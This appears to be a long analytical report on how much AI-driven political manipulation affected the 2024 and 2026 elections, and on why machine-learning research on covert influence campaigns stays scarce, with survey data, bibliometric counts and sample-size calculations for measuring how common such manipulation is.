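Neither study assigned exposure at random. Bail and colleagues considered an experiment with troll-style messages but judged it highly unethical. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* objects that the people who saw Agency content differed from those who did not, which confounds estimates of its impact. This matters most when applying the results to other voters, because committed partisans had little room to become more partisan, so the lack of change among them is weak evidence about how undecided people would have reacted. The same paper cites a working paper that found changes in the frequency and tone of users' tweets after Agency bots contacted them. That finding is also only a correlation, and it concerns behaviour on Twitter rather than votes.

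### The 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, the first big election year after ChatGPT's release. In January the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. By December, several reviews had concluded that AI had mattered less than people feared.

Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the main election periods. Anthropic put election-related use at under 0.5 percent for the year and just over 1 percent shortly before the US vote. Meta's figure excludes posts that fact-checkers didn't examine, and neither company reported how many voters saw AI-made propaganda.

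The most informative review is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), in which the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in Wired's database of political AI use. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to avoid arrest. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar material without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each. They concluded that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand, and that AI did little to change the supply.

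The cost estimate is persuasive for a single video and mostly holds for a state that wants hundreds. At $300 each, the 700 or so videos that Operation Overload made in 2025 would have cost roughly $210,000 without AI, about a sixth of what the Internet Research Agency's parent project spent in one month. The saving on a large batch would matter much more to a local activist or a small firm. The review also counts each case equally, whether a thousand people saw the video or ten million did. It includes only fakes that a journalist noticed.

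### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's presidential election did the most to sustain alarm about online manipulation in 2024, though it had little to do with deepfakes. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist critical of NATO who had been polling in single digits, won the first round on 24 November with 22.9 percent of the vote. He reported no campaign spending and had campaigned largely on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign.

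Two days earlier, the president had declassified intelligence files on the campaign. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks, including almost 800 that had existed since 2016 with little activity. They also described one supporter who had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users in a month. These claims about behaviour and money support a finding that Georgescu's campaign broke the rules on funding and transparency.

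The files offered much weaker evidence that Russia was responsible. They described similarities to Russian campaigns in Ukraine and Moldova but contained no direct evidence that Moscow had directed this one. Later that month the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The party said that others had hijacked the campaign. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general accused Russia of waging a hybrid campaign against the country. This accusation was more formal, but it was not a court finding.

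The files also contained no estimate of how many votes the campaign had won, but the result gives an idea of how many it needed to put Georgescu in the run-off. He finished 3.8 points ahead of the third-placed candidate, so he would have missed the run-off only if about a sixth of his voters had abstained. That is a large effect by the standards of the American research, but Georgescu was little known, and persuasion has had larger effects in experiments when voters knew less about a candidate. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second and third place.

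Romania repeated the election in May 2025 and barred Georgescu from running. With Georgescu's support, another nationalist, George Simion, won 41 percent of the first-round vote but lost the run-off. This suggests that most of the demand for such a candidate was real. However, the annulment had angered many voters, so Simion's vote is a poor guide to how Georgescu would have done without TikTok.

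### Celebrity deepfakes before the 2026 midterms

From early September 2026, deepfake videos on X showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging Americans not to vote for Democrats in the congressional elections of 3 November. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, traced the videos to a Russian network called Matryoshka, which other researchers call Operation Overload.

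In October, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democratic members of Congress's intelligence committees, told Politico that a classified report on Russian interference had concluded that Moscow was using AI tools to undermine trust in candidates and the election. Meduza's headline attributes the link between Russia and the celebrity videos to US intelligence, but its article attributes it to Bot Blocker. The link to Russia is still likely to be right, because the videos carried the logos of real news outlets, a tactic this network often uses.

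Bloomberg, whose findings Meduza summarises, reported that the operators had inflated the posts' view counts. Some posts reached 200,000 views within an hour, but the count then stopped completely, and they drew almost no likes or reposts. At the price that the NATO centre's researchers found on X in late 2025, 200,000 views would cost only about €13. One reason operators might buy views is that these count towards performance targets as much as real ones do. In the talk that CREST summarised, Shapiro argued that the performance measures Russian operatives use inflate the impact of their work.

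The same doubt applies to the fabricated video of the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, one post of which passed 1.3 million views. Bond (2026) reports in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers saw these efforts as a return to tactics from earlier elections.

Investigators may also have missed more operations than in earlier years. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. If fewer organisations share leads, a low number of discovered operations is weaker evidence that few took place.

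### AI in open campaign advertising

Most of the AI-made political material that Americans saw in 2026 probably came from American campaigns and their allies, who published it under their own names. In Georgia, Brad Raffensperger's campaign for governor used AI to show Republican rivals firing guns into the air, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). In Texas, PolitiFact reported, a group called Citizens for Sanity published ads in which a lifelike AI version of Talarico said things he never said. These ads can mislead people about what a candidate said or did, but they are open advertising, not influence operations.

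The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted ads made with AI through the year. According to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the team includes an ad if a disclaimer says it used AI, if news media or the tracking company AdImpact have identified AI in it, or if the project's coders suspect AI and colleagues confirm it. AdImpact then estimates how much the sponsor spent on showing the ad.

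| Date of report | AI ads identified | Spending on them | Share of ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | not given here |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% |

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the entire 2024 cycle. The 2026 figures are almost certainly too low, since AI is often hard to detect and only 27 percent of the 220 ads disclosed its use. Coders probably looked harder in 2026 than in 2024, but that can hardly explain a rise of more than 2,700-fold.

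After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total and reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. For the share of ads to rise from 81 to 90 percent in four weeks, sponsors would have had to add about 200 ads, all of them Republican, so the later percentage may measure spending or come from a different count.

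These sums are mainly the price of airtime, which AI does not make cheaper, and they include the full spending on an ad even if AI enhanced only one picture in it. They are modest compared with total spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put advertising in Senate races alone at $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October. But they are large compared with the budgets of covert campaigns. Sponsors spent an average of over $600,000 on each AI ad, six times what the Internet Research Agency spent on all its American advertisements in two years.

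### What the midterm results show

Republicans, who had used AI in their ads by far the most, suffered heavy losses. Talarico won in Texas, although he was one of the year's most deepfaked candidates. Republican strategists believe campaigns are still learning how to use AI, according to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

The results are weak evidence that the AI ads had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. Pro-Democratic advertisers accounted for only 27 percent of the $96 million spent on the Texas Senate race in the two weeks to 11 October. Talarico overcame a large disadvantage in advertising overall, so his victory is little evidence about the AI ads in particular. A better test would be to show randomly chosen voters either an AI ad or a conventional ad with the same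 message.

Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warned before the election that the most important uses of AI might not be known until 2027 or beyond. It noted that the Trump campaign's heavy use of digital advertising, and its work with the data company Cambridge Analytica, became clear only after the 2016 vote.

### Whether the alarm is overstated

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, have argued since 2023 that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they and Hugo Mercier examined three ways AI was expected to make misinformation worse. They argued that more misinformation would change little because people already ignore most of it, that better quality would add little because older tools could already produce convincing fakes, and that personalised messages had shown small effects. Simon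 and Altay maintained this view after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

Shapiro told an audience in 2025 that Americans' direct exposure to influence operations was tiny, so any operation that worked in the United States would have to work by some other means. He also thought small, short-lived effects were possible on less prominent issues.

Much of the later evidence supports the sceptics. Tailoring messages brought only tiny gains, for example, and AI-written comments had small audiences. The sceptics' case is weakest on chatbot conversations, which were much more persuasive in experiments, though nobody has shown that an operator can get many voters to talk to a chatbot about politics.

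Their critics can reply that most of the reassuring evidence comes from US presidential races, where persuasion is hardest. American voters in 2016 had strong views on Trump and Clinton and saw a great deal of other coverage. Chatbots, too, moved opposing voters much further in Canada and Poland than in the US presidential race. Shapiro agrees that researchers know too little about other regions and said that operations in conflict settings were "almost completely unstudied", according to CREST. A rumour in a country at war, or in one with few independent news outlets, competes with much less other coverage than a tweet about Clinton did.

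The studies of the Internet Research Agency also do not cover domestic manipulation, which may well be more common. A foreign operator's main problem is finding an audience, but a governing party has real supporters, well-known politicians and often friendly broadcasters to spread its material. Eady and colleagues found that politicians' posts outnumbered Russian ones by nine to one in users' timelines. A false claim that a leading politician repeats can therefore reach far more people than one that stays among fake accounts. This supports concern about political manipulation in general, but it also supports Simon and Altay's doubts about treating AI as the main problem.

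Slow damage to trust is harder to assess. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that Susan Hyde, a political scientist at Berkeley, is concerned about whether voters can make informed decisions if they can no longer trust the information they receive. Studies that follow people for a month or even eight months would miss a decline over many years. Trust in elections can also fall for many reasons, and exaggerated reports of manipulation may be one of them. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked. Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency, and its article about AI lies flooding American voters' feeds is an example of how a foreign government can use such concern.

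Close races give the critics an argument that evidence may never settle. Suppose that a campaign moved 0.1 percent of voters from one candidate to the other, enough to overturn a margin of just under 0.2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that in a simple experiment with two equal groups, researchers would need

*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.001² ≈ 3.9 million people in each group.

If researchers knew each participant's earlier preferences, they would need fewer participants, but still hundreds of thousands. A study of 1,496 people could therefore find no effect even if a campaign had decided a very close election. The same is true of many other small influences, such as a local scandal or bad weather on polling day, so the mere possibility of a decisive effect is a poor reason to worry more about online manipulation than about those.

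## How much machine-learning researchers study it, and why not more

Machine learning is well suited to finding coordinated accounts among millions of users, or propaganda among billions of posts. Yet social scientists did much of the research on whether manipulation reaches and persuades people, and critics complain that machine-learning researchers have paid the subject little attention. Whether they are right depends on which papers one counts, because there are many on fake news and deepfakes but far fewer on covert campaigns and the accounts behind them.

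### Counts of papers

Chaudhari and Pawar (2021), in *Propaganda analysis in social media*, searched the academic database Scopus for work from 2010 to early 2020. They found that the study of propaganda on social media was rooted in the social sciences and that computer science was "catching up", even though their review was about the use of natural language processing (software that analyses human language), which should have favoured computer science. Few papers had many citations, which suggested to them that researchers contributed only occasionally.

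Computer science has a larger role in a review of 1,261 publications on misinformation, disinformation and fake news from 2010 to 2021. Zhang and Osorio (2026), summarising the review in *Misinformation and Disinformation in the Age of AI for Engineering*, report that computer science supplied 18.6 percent of the publications, second to communication research at 30.1 percent and more than psychology and political science combined.

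These figures show how much of the literature computer scientists write. They do not show how much of their own effort computer scientists spend on it, which is a different ratio:

attention = a field's papers on the subject / all of the field's papers.

Computer science is a huge field, so it could supply a fifth of a small literature while hardly noticing the subject.

*Conceptualizing Propaganda in Contemporary Scientific Activity* (Vorontsova, Plastun and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, of 7,973 publications from 2000 to 2026, but it cannot be used to measure how much machine-learning researchers study the topic because it searched only the social sciences, arts and humanities. Its subject is propaganda within academic life, and its search terms also included "manipulation" and "research", which appear together in many papers that have nothing to do with politics.

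The literature is growing. *Navigating the Disinformation Maze* (Tătaru, Domenteanu and colleagues, 2024) found 1,394 English-language articles published between 1980 and 2023 with "disinformation" in the title or keywords, 429 of them in 2023. Zhang and Osorio counted 1,850 computer science and engineering papers published between 2019 and March 2026 that mention AI together with misinformation, fake news or deepfakes. The yearly number nearly doubled each year from 2022 to 2025.

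The best estimate of how much researchers study the subject comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. With this weighting, the total was 3,578 academic papers and 1,527 corporate ones. The study searched their titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk or use. The percentages here are calculated from its counts.

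| Area | Academic papers | Share of academic total | Corporate papers | Share of corporate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" such risks. The numbers for misinformation are small, but it ties with medicine as the most studied of the eight areas at universities. The table suggests that researchers on generative AI write little about any particular use of it, not that they avoid misinformation.

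The count is also imprecise. The misinformation keywords include "spam" and "phishing", which add papers about ordinary fraud, but omit "propaganda", "bot" and "influence operation". The sample covers only papers that mention generative AI or related models, so it would miss most work on networks of accounts. Companies also publish much of what they know about manipulation in takedown reports rather than research papers.

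The most direct test of the complaint would be to compare the number of papers on manipulation at the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) with the number at language-processing and web-science conferences. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) assembled 60,406 papers from seven AI and language-processing conferences between 2014 and 2024 to compare the conferences' size and influence. A researcher could get much of the data by searching this collection by topic, but would have to add ICML, the web-science conferences and the workshops, which it leaves out.

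Citations give slight evidence of how much machine-learning researchers study the topic. For each of their two largest groups, fake news detection and deepfake detection, Zhang and Osorio list the four works that do most to connect other research. Only one of the eight, a paper on speech synthesis, appeared at NeurIPS.

### What computer scientists do study

Workshops matter to such a count because language-processing researchers have held their main competitions on propaganda at them. In these competitions, called shared tasks, organisers release labelled texts and score every team on the same test. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) describes one from a project run by the Qatar Computing Research Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A year later, a second, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), asked teams to find propaganda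 techniques in news articles, and at least eight published papers on their entries. One of these, *BPGC at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), traces the work back to a 2009 attempt to detect lies in statements about abortion, the death penalty and people's best friends. In 2023 another SemEval task covered persuasion techniques in several languages.

The shared tasks are good evidence that computer scientists study propaganda, but they focus on the wording of news articles and do not involve identifying who is behind a text.

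The wider literature has a similar emphasis. Zhang and Osorio grouped the works that researchers in this area tend to cite together. The ten largest groups contain 954 works. Of these, 516 are in groups on fake images, video or sound, 254 are in groups on fake news detection, and only 40 are in the group on how fakes affect society. No group is about coordinated accounts or influence operations. This is partly because the search terms did not include "bot", "propaganda" or "coordinated". But Zhang and Osorio also analysed more than 12,000 papers that cited their original set, so a large body of work on these topics would probably have shown up.

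Disinformation research more broadly is also divided by discipline. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) mapped the works cited by 1,521 disinformation papers and found separate foundations for computational detection, journalism, the philosophy of disinformation and the study of propaganda as political communication. A computer scientist can therefore work on detection for years with little reason to read about how campaigns operate.

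Research on coordination is the main exception. The 125 papers that Mannocci and colleagues reviewed appeared mostly in computer science venues, and the yearly number has risen steadily since 2018, apart from a small dip in 2023. But most of the methods come from network science. The survey lists 32 works that used data mining or machine learning, and only nine of those trained models on labelled examples. The total would be larger if the reviewers had included papers on bot detection that don't consider coordination.

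Machine-learning specialists are also well represented among people who work on AI and disinformation. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) reports a small survey of people with a recent publication or project on the subject. AI or machine-learning researchers and developers made up 39 percent of respondents, and specialists in disinformation, fact-checking, journalism and media made up 26 percent. The organisers chose whom to invite, so these shares are weak evidence about the whole field.

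The complaint is therefore too broad. Computer scientists publish a great deal on false text and fake images, and a smaller group, mostly network scientists, studies coordinated accounts. But machine-learning research on covert campaigns themselves remains scarce, especially on current ones that use LLMs and run on several platforms.

### Concern and research priorities

Lack of concern does not explain this scarcity well. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,345 people rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. About 86 percent said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer, 73 percent, said so of AI helping dangerous groups make weapons such as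 engineered viruses.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey from the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable responses from people who had recently written papers on AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77 percent picked misinformation and fake news from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, more than picked any other harm. When respondents had to name their biggest worry in their own words, only 8.8 percent named misinformation, though it was the third most common answer after malicious use and misuse in general.

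The two results are compatible because ticking an item on a list doesn't require ranking it above the others. Most AI researchers regard political falsehoods as a real harm, but few regard them as the main one. A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with this. In late 2025, 272 AI experts, not all of them machine-learning researchers, each chose three of 24 risks. Disinformation and influence came third, chosen by 22.1 percent of the experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent.

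Researchers also do not necessarily want to work on what worries them. The 2023 survey covered the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system do what people want rather than exactly what they ask for. More than half of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other AI problems. The same could easily be true of manipulation, particularly if researchers see it as a problem for governments and social media companies.

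Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic future risks. Their counts give the first explanation some support. Companies published three times as many papers on accuracy, where failures make a product worse, as on misinformation, while universities published about half as many on accuracy as on misinformation. The second explanation doesn't fit most AI researchers, because only 3 percent of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues were most worried about existential risk. It could still apply to a few influential companies whose leaders hold different views from the rest of the field.

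### The loss of platform data

To train a program to recognise an operation, researchers need data on both the accounts that took part and ordinary accounts that discussed the same subjects at the same time. Twitter's public archive contained only the accounts that took part. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) adds the ordinary accounts for 26 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors.

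For each campaign, they listed the hashtags the operation's accounts had used, found other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same day, and downloaded up to 100 of each account's posts from that date. This produced over 13 million posts from 303,000 accounts. They relied on Twitter's API, and they report that new data became prohibitively expensive once the company ended researchers' access. Many older collections also became useless because their creators, to respect the platform's rules, had published only post IDs, which other researchers had to look up through the API.

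The new collection does not depend on the API, but it has other weaknesses. In the median campaign, the ordinary accounts covered only 31 percent of the operation's hashtags and 44 percent of the dates it was active. Some accounts may also be wrongly labeled as ordinary. If an operation used the hashtag #crypto, for example, the comparison group could include spammers promoting a cryptocurrency, and a program that correctly flagged them would be penalized for a false alarm.

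The number of posts also makes the collection look larger than it is. The most important question is whether a program would catch a campaign it has never seen. Accounts within a campaign resemble one another, so researchers have 26 examples for answering that question rather than millions. They can learn little from those examples about operators who use chatbots, because the archive stopped growing at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

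The labels come from Twitter. Outsiders can check whether the accounts behaved alike, but they rarely have the login records that helped the company link them. If Twitter missed an operation, its accounts may be in the comparison group, labeled as ordinary users. A program trained on this material therefore learns to find the kind of operation that Twitter could already find.

Other platforms never released as much. Facebook mostly published reports about the networks it removed, and Reddit identified 944 suspicious accounts that might have belonged to the Internet Research Agency. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers also have almost no access to AI companies' records of how people use their models.

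Lost data cannot be the whole explanation, however. Chaudhari and Pawar found that computer science was still catching up in early 2020, when Twitter posts were cheap to obtain and Twitter's archive of operations was open. The number of papers on coordination kept rising after access closed, apart from the dip in 2023. The loss seems to have affected what researchers study more than how much they publish. For instance, Pote and colleagues had to use operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021 for their 2026 study of the apps behind fake accounts.

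The loss also affected a field that depended heavily on Twitter. Seckin and colleagues note that most research on influence operations has used Twitter data, so researchers had invested little in methods for other platforms. That is a serious gap when a campaign like Călin Georgescu's in Romania takes place largely on TikTok. A bias towards English is harder to establish. Twitter's archive includes campaigns from Cuba, China and Ecuador, and the 2023 shared task was multilingual. The bibliometric studies are not enough to settle this, because some count only papers written in English.

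### What European law has reopened

The European Union has restored some access through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to provide data to researchers who study "systemic risks", including harm to elections. In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered platforms and ChatGPT to the list of covered search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

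In practice the access is limited. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, calls Article 40 "helpful, but not a perfect solution". One difficulty is that the Act never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies take advantage of this by interpreting the word narrowly, as anonymised totals and datasets they have defined in advance.

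That interpretation would make the data useless for research on coordination. A program that looks for accounts sharing the same links needs a separate record for each account. A table of each link's total shares would not help, because 500 shares could come from 500 strangers or from ten accounts posting 50 times each.

Companies have also resisted giving researchers access. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first decision that a company had broken the Act, against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. There seem to be no public totals of requests granted or refused, so it is unclear how much of the lost access researchers have regained.

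ChatGPT's place on the list could eventually matter more than access to posts. When chatbots repeated a false accusation against James Talarico in October 2026, nobody outside the companies knew how many people had asked about it. If a similar case occurs during a European election, researchers could try to obtain that number from OpenAI under Article 40, though the company might argue that the Act does not cover such data.

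### Labels and benchmarks

Even with full access to posts, researchers would have to decide which ones count as manipulation. *Decoding the Sociotechnical Dimensions of Digital Misinformation* (2024) reviewed 788 computer science papers on false information published between 1994 and 2020. Only 96 explicitly defined both misinformation and disinformation. Another 217 defined at least one type of false information, and the remaining 475 only implied their definitions, often by referring to other people's work. Two programs described as disinformation detectors may therefore detect different things.

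People who label the data disagree too, as the two experts who checked the Moltbook posts sometimes did. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) combines an LLM's first attempt at labelling with human judgement. This could make labelling cheaper and more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If people tend to accept the model's suggestions, its mistakes will end up in the data that others use to train and test their programs.

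Machine-learning research advances largely through benchmarks, fixed sets of labelled examples on which anyone can try to beat the best score. Fake images suit this method because whoever builds the benchmark knows which images are fake. Such benchmarks seem to attract a lot of research. In Zhang and Osorio's data, *Celeb-DF*, a set of deepfake videos from 2020, has 1,180 citations, compared with 343 for a well-known study of fake news in the 2016 US election.

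There is no equivalent for influence operations, where the true answer may be in a company's login records or known only to the operators. An investigation can take months and end without proof of who was responsible, which makes it risky for a doctoral student who needs to publish. No study seems to have measured how much these obstacles affect what researchers choose to work on, but the concentration of papers on deepfakes and fake news is what one would expect if they did.

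Benchmarks can also make the problem look easier than it is. *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents* (2020) warned that researchers usually assumed they had plenty of labelled examples from the same kind of source they were testing, which could make propaganda detection seem solved. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, adds to this impression. It is the share of items that a program classifies correctly, so if one post in a thousand is propaganda, a program that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate. *Truth in Text* (2025) used accuracy to compare results from 40 studies of machine-learning detectors.

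### Ethical limits and political pressure

Some of the most informative research would be unethical. Bail and colleagues decided against exposing people to troll-style messages in an experiment for this reason, and a researcher who ran fake political personas on a real platform would be deceiving voters.

Privacy protections also limit research, though less obviously. Before Seckin and colleagues published their data, they removed locations and replaced account names, post numbers and web addresses with irreversible codes. This protects hundreds of thousands of people who had merely used the same hashtag as an operation. Researchers can still see that two accounts shared the same link, but they cannot open it or look for it on another platform.

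Politics has also become an obstacle in the United States. In 2020 American computer scientists included disinformation among the areas of "pressing national need" that they present to policymakers every four years. The National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of academic computer science, supported their paper, *An Agenda for Disinformation Research* (Bliss, Bradley and colleagues, 2020). In April 2025 the agency began cancelling grants for research on misinformation and disinformation, saying that such work could be used to restrict Americans' freedom of speech.

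By then the country had lost much of the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of its best-known research groups. The observatory had investigated influence operations since 2019, and its researchers helped write the 2023 forecast on language models. Republicans in Congress and conservative activists accused it of helping the government censor Americans, which it denied, and it faced subpoenas and lawsuits. Its founding director left in 2023, and most of the remaining staff left or learned in 2024 that their contracts would not be renewed. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group because of outside pressure and said some of the work would continue.

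Political pressure came too late to explain why computer science was behind in 2020, and it did not stop the literature as a whole from growing. Zhang and Osorio's yearly totals were still nearly doubling in 2025, though they include work from every country and papers often appear a year or more after the research began. Researchers who publicly link a network of accounts to a government or party have more reason to expect a subpoena than those who improve deepfake detectors, so the pressure discourages a kind of research that was already scarce.

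## The case for and against more machine-learning research

There may be little research on a subject because it isn't important enough to justify more. Most studies that looked for effects of covert manipulation on voters detected none. Machine-learning researchers who study influence operations also have less time to study fraud or cyberattacks, where criminals already use AI to do well-documented harm. Anyone who argues for more research therefore has to explain what it would find out or prevent.

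### A quantity that nobody has tracked

Nobody has a reliable measure of how common manipulation is from year to year, and even large expert assessments lack one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, judged that the use of AI to influence people was "documented but not yet widespread" and found little systematic evidence that it was effective compared with human propaganda. The report also gave reasons to expect limits: reaching an audience often costs more than producing the material, and people who encounter several competing views may be harder to sway.

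Elsewhere in the report, they list influence operations at "sustained high levels" between 2024 and 2025 and conclude that AI has probably contributed, because several sources describe operators using it to expand their work. The two judgements are compatible, since an operator can produce far more without reaching anyone. But the evidence for the trend is weak, because the passage they quote for it is a forecast that such activity will "almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume", not an observation.

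The available figures also differ. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports that AI generated 24 percent of the false or misleading posts sampled on TikTok in October 2025, and 19 percent on YouTube. Different platforms, dates and definitions may explain much of this gap, but nobody can tell how much without a common method.

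Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and its partners measured how common false or misleading posts were on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, in spring 2025 and again in October. In each round they sampled 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. They calculated prevalence by dividing the number of false or misleading posts by the total number of false or misleading, credible and unverifiable posts. Between the two rounds, prevalence rose from about 20 to 25 percent on TikTok and from about 8.5 to 12 percent on YouTube, and stayed roughly level on the other four platforms.

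These rises are less certain than they look. TikTok and YouTube were also the two platforms that gave the team API access for the second round. The team had apparently gathered the earlier posts through search functions and third-party tools, so the change of method may explain part of the increase. About half the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, so the results do not describe everything on a platform. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, reanalysed the first round and found that the choice of keywords could add more uncertainty than the sampling did. The second report's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. Because the sample is weighted by views, an operator can also raise its chance of being included by buying views.

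The project also measured false posts in general rather than influence operations. Of the false posts, 43 percent were about health, and a fact-checker who reads a post about lemon juice and cancer cannot tell whether its author believes it, let alone who employs them.

One reason to measure exposure, even if it changes few minds, is that the sceptics' own case depends on the measurement. In the talk summarised by CREST, Shapiro said that Americans' direct exposure was tiny. A good series of prevalence measurements could confirm this and let researchers move on to something else. It could also show whether exposure is as small in countries at war, where there has been almost no research. But even a doubling of prevalence would not by itself show that anyone had changed their vote.

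### What a trend study needs

A worked illustration gives an idea of the effort. Suppose that manipulative posts rise from 1 percent of all posts in one period to 1.5 percent in the next, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise with a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If people read a random sample from each period and label every post correctly, the number they need per period is

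*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700.

Now suppose that a classifier does the reading and correctly identifies 90 percent of manipulative posts and 95 percent of ordinary ones. It flags a share *q* = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which is 5.85 percent in the first period and 6.275 percent in the second. The difference to detect has shrunk and the noise has grown, so

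*n* = 7.84 × (0.0551 + 0.0588) / 0.00425² ≈ 49,000.

A computer can easily classify 49,000 posts, but this calculation assumes that the error rates are known and constant. A drop in accuracy on ordinary posts from 95 to 94.6 percent would be enough to produce the same apparent rise.

Researchers can measure the error rates again in each period, but that takes many human labels. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), a review of the standard correction from epidemiology, gives a formula for the uncertainty that estimated error rates add. In this example, where false alarms outnumber manipulative posts several times over, people would have to read about 40,000 ordinary posts per period to estimate the false alarm rate precisely enough, even if the classifier had processed an unlimited number of posts. It would be much less work to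 read 7,700 random posts and ignore the classifier.

The classifier's scores are better used to decide which posts people should read, as Wu and Resnick (2024) suggest in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. If researchers ran the classifier on a very large random collection of posts, took about two fifths of their reading sample from the flagged posts, and weighted the results accordingly, roughly 2,100 human labels per period would be enough.

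| Design | Posts classified per period | Posts read by people per period |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no classifier | none | 7,700 |
| Classifier, error rates known exactly | 49,000 | none |
| Classifier, false alarm rate measured each period | unlimited | about 40,000 |
| Classifier chooses what people read | very many | about 2,100 |

Wu and Resnick also tested what happens when researchers label only one period and extrapolate to the next. Researchers must assume either that posts with a given score remain equally likely to be of the kind they are counting, or that each kind of post keeps getting the same range of scores. In a simulation where the true share rose from 20 to 60 percent, the right assumption gave an estimate of about 60 percent with either a strong or a weak classifier. The wrong assumption gave 53 percent with the strong classifier and 24 percent with the weak one.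 The strong classifier's smaller error is an argument for building better detectors, but operators who switch to chatbots could make both assumptions false.

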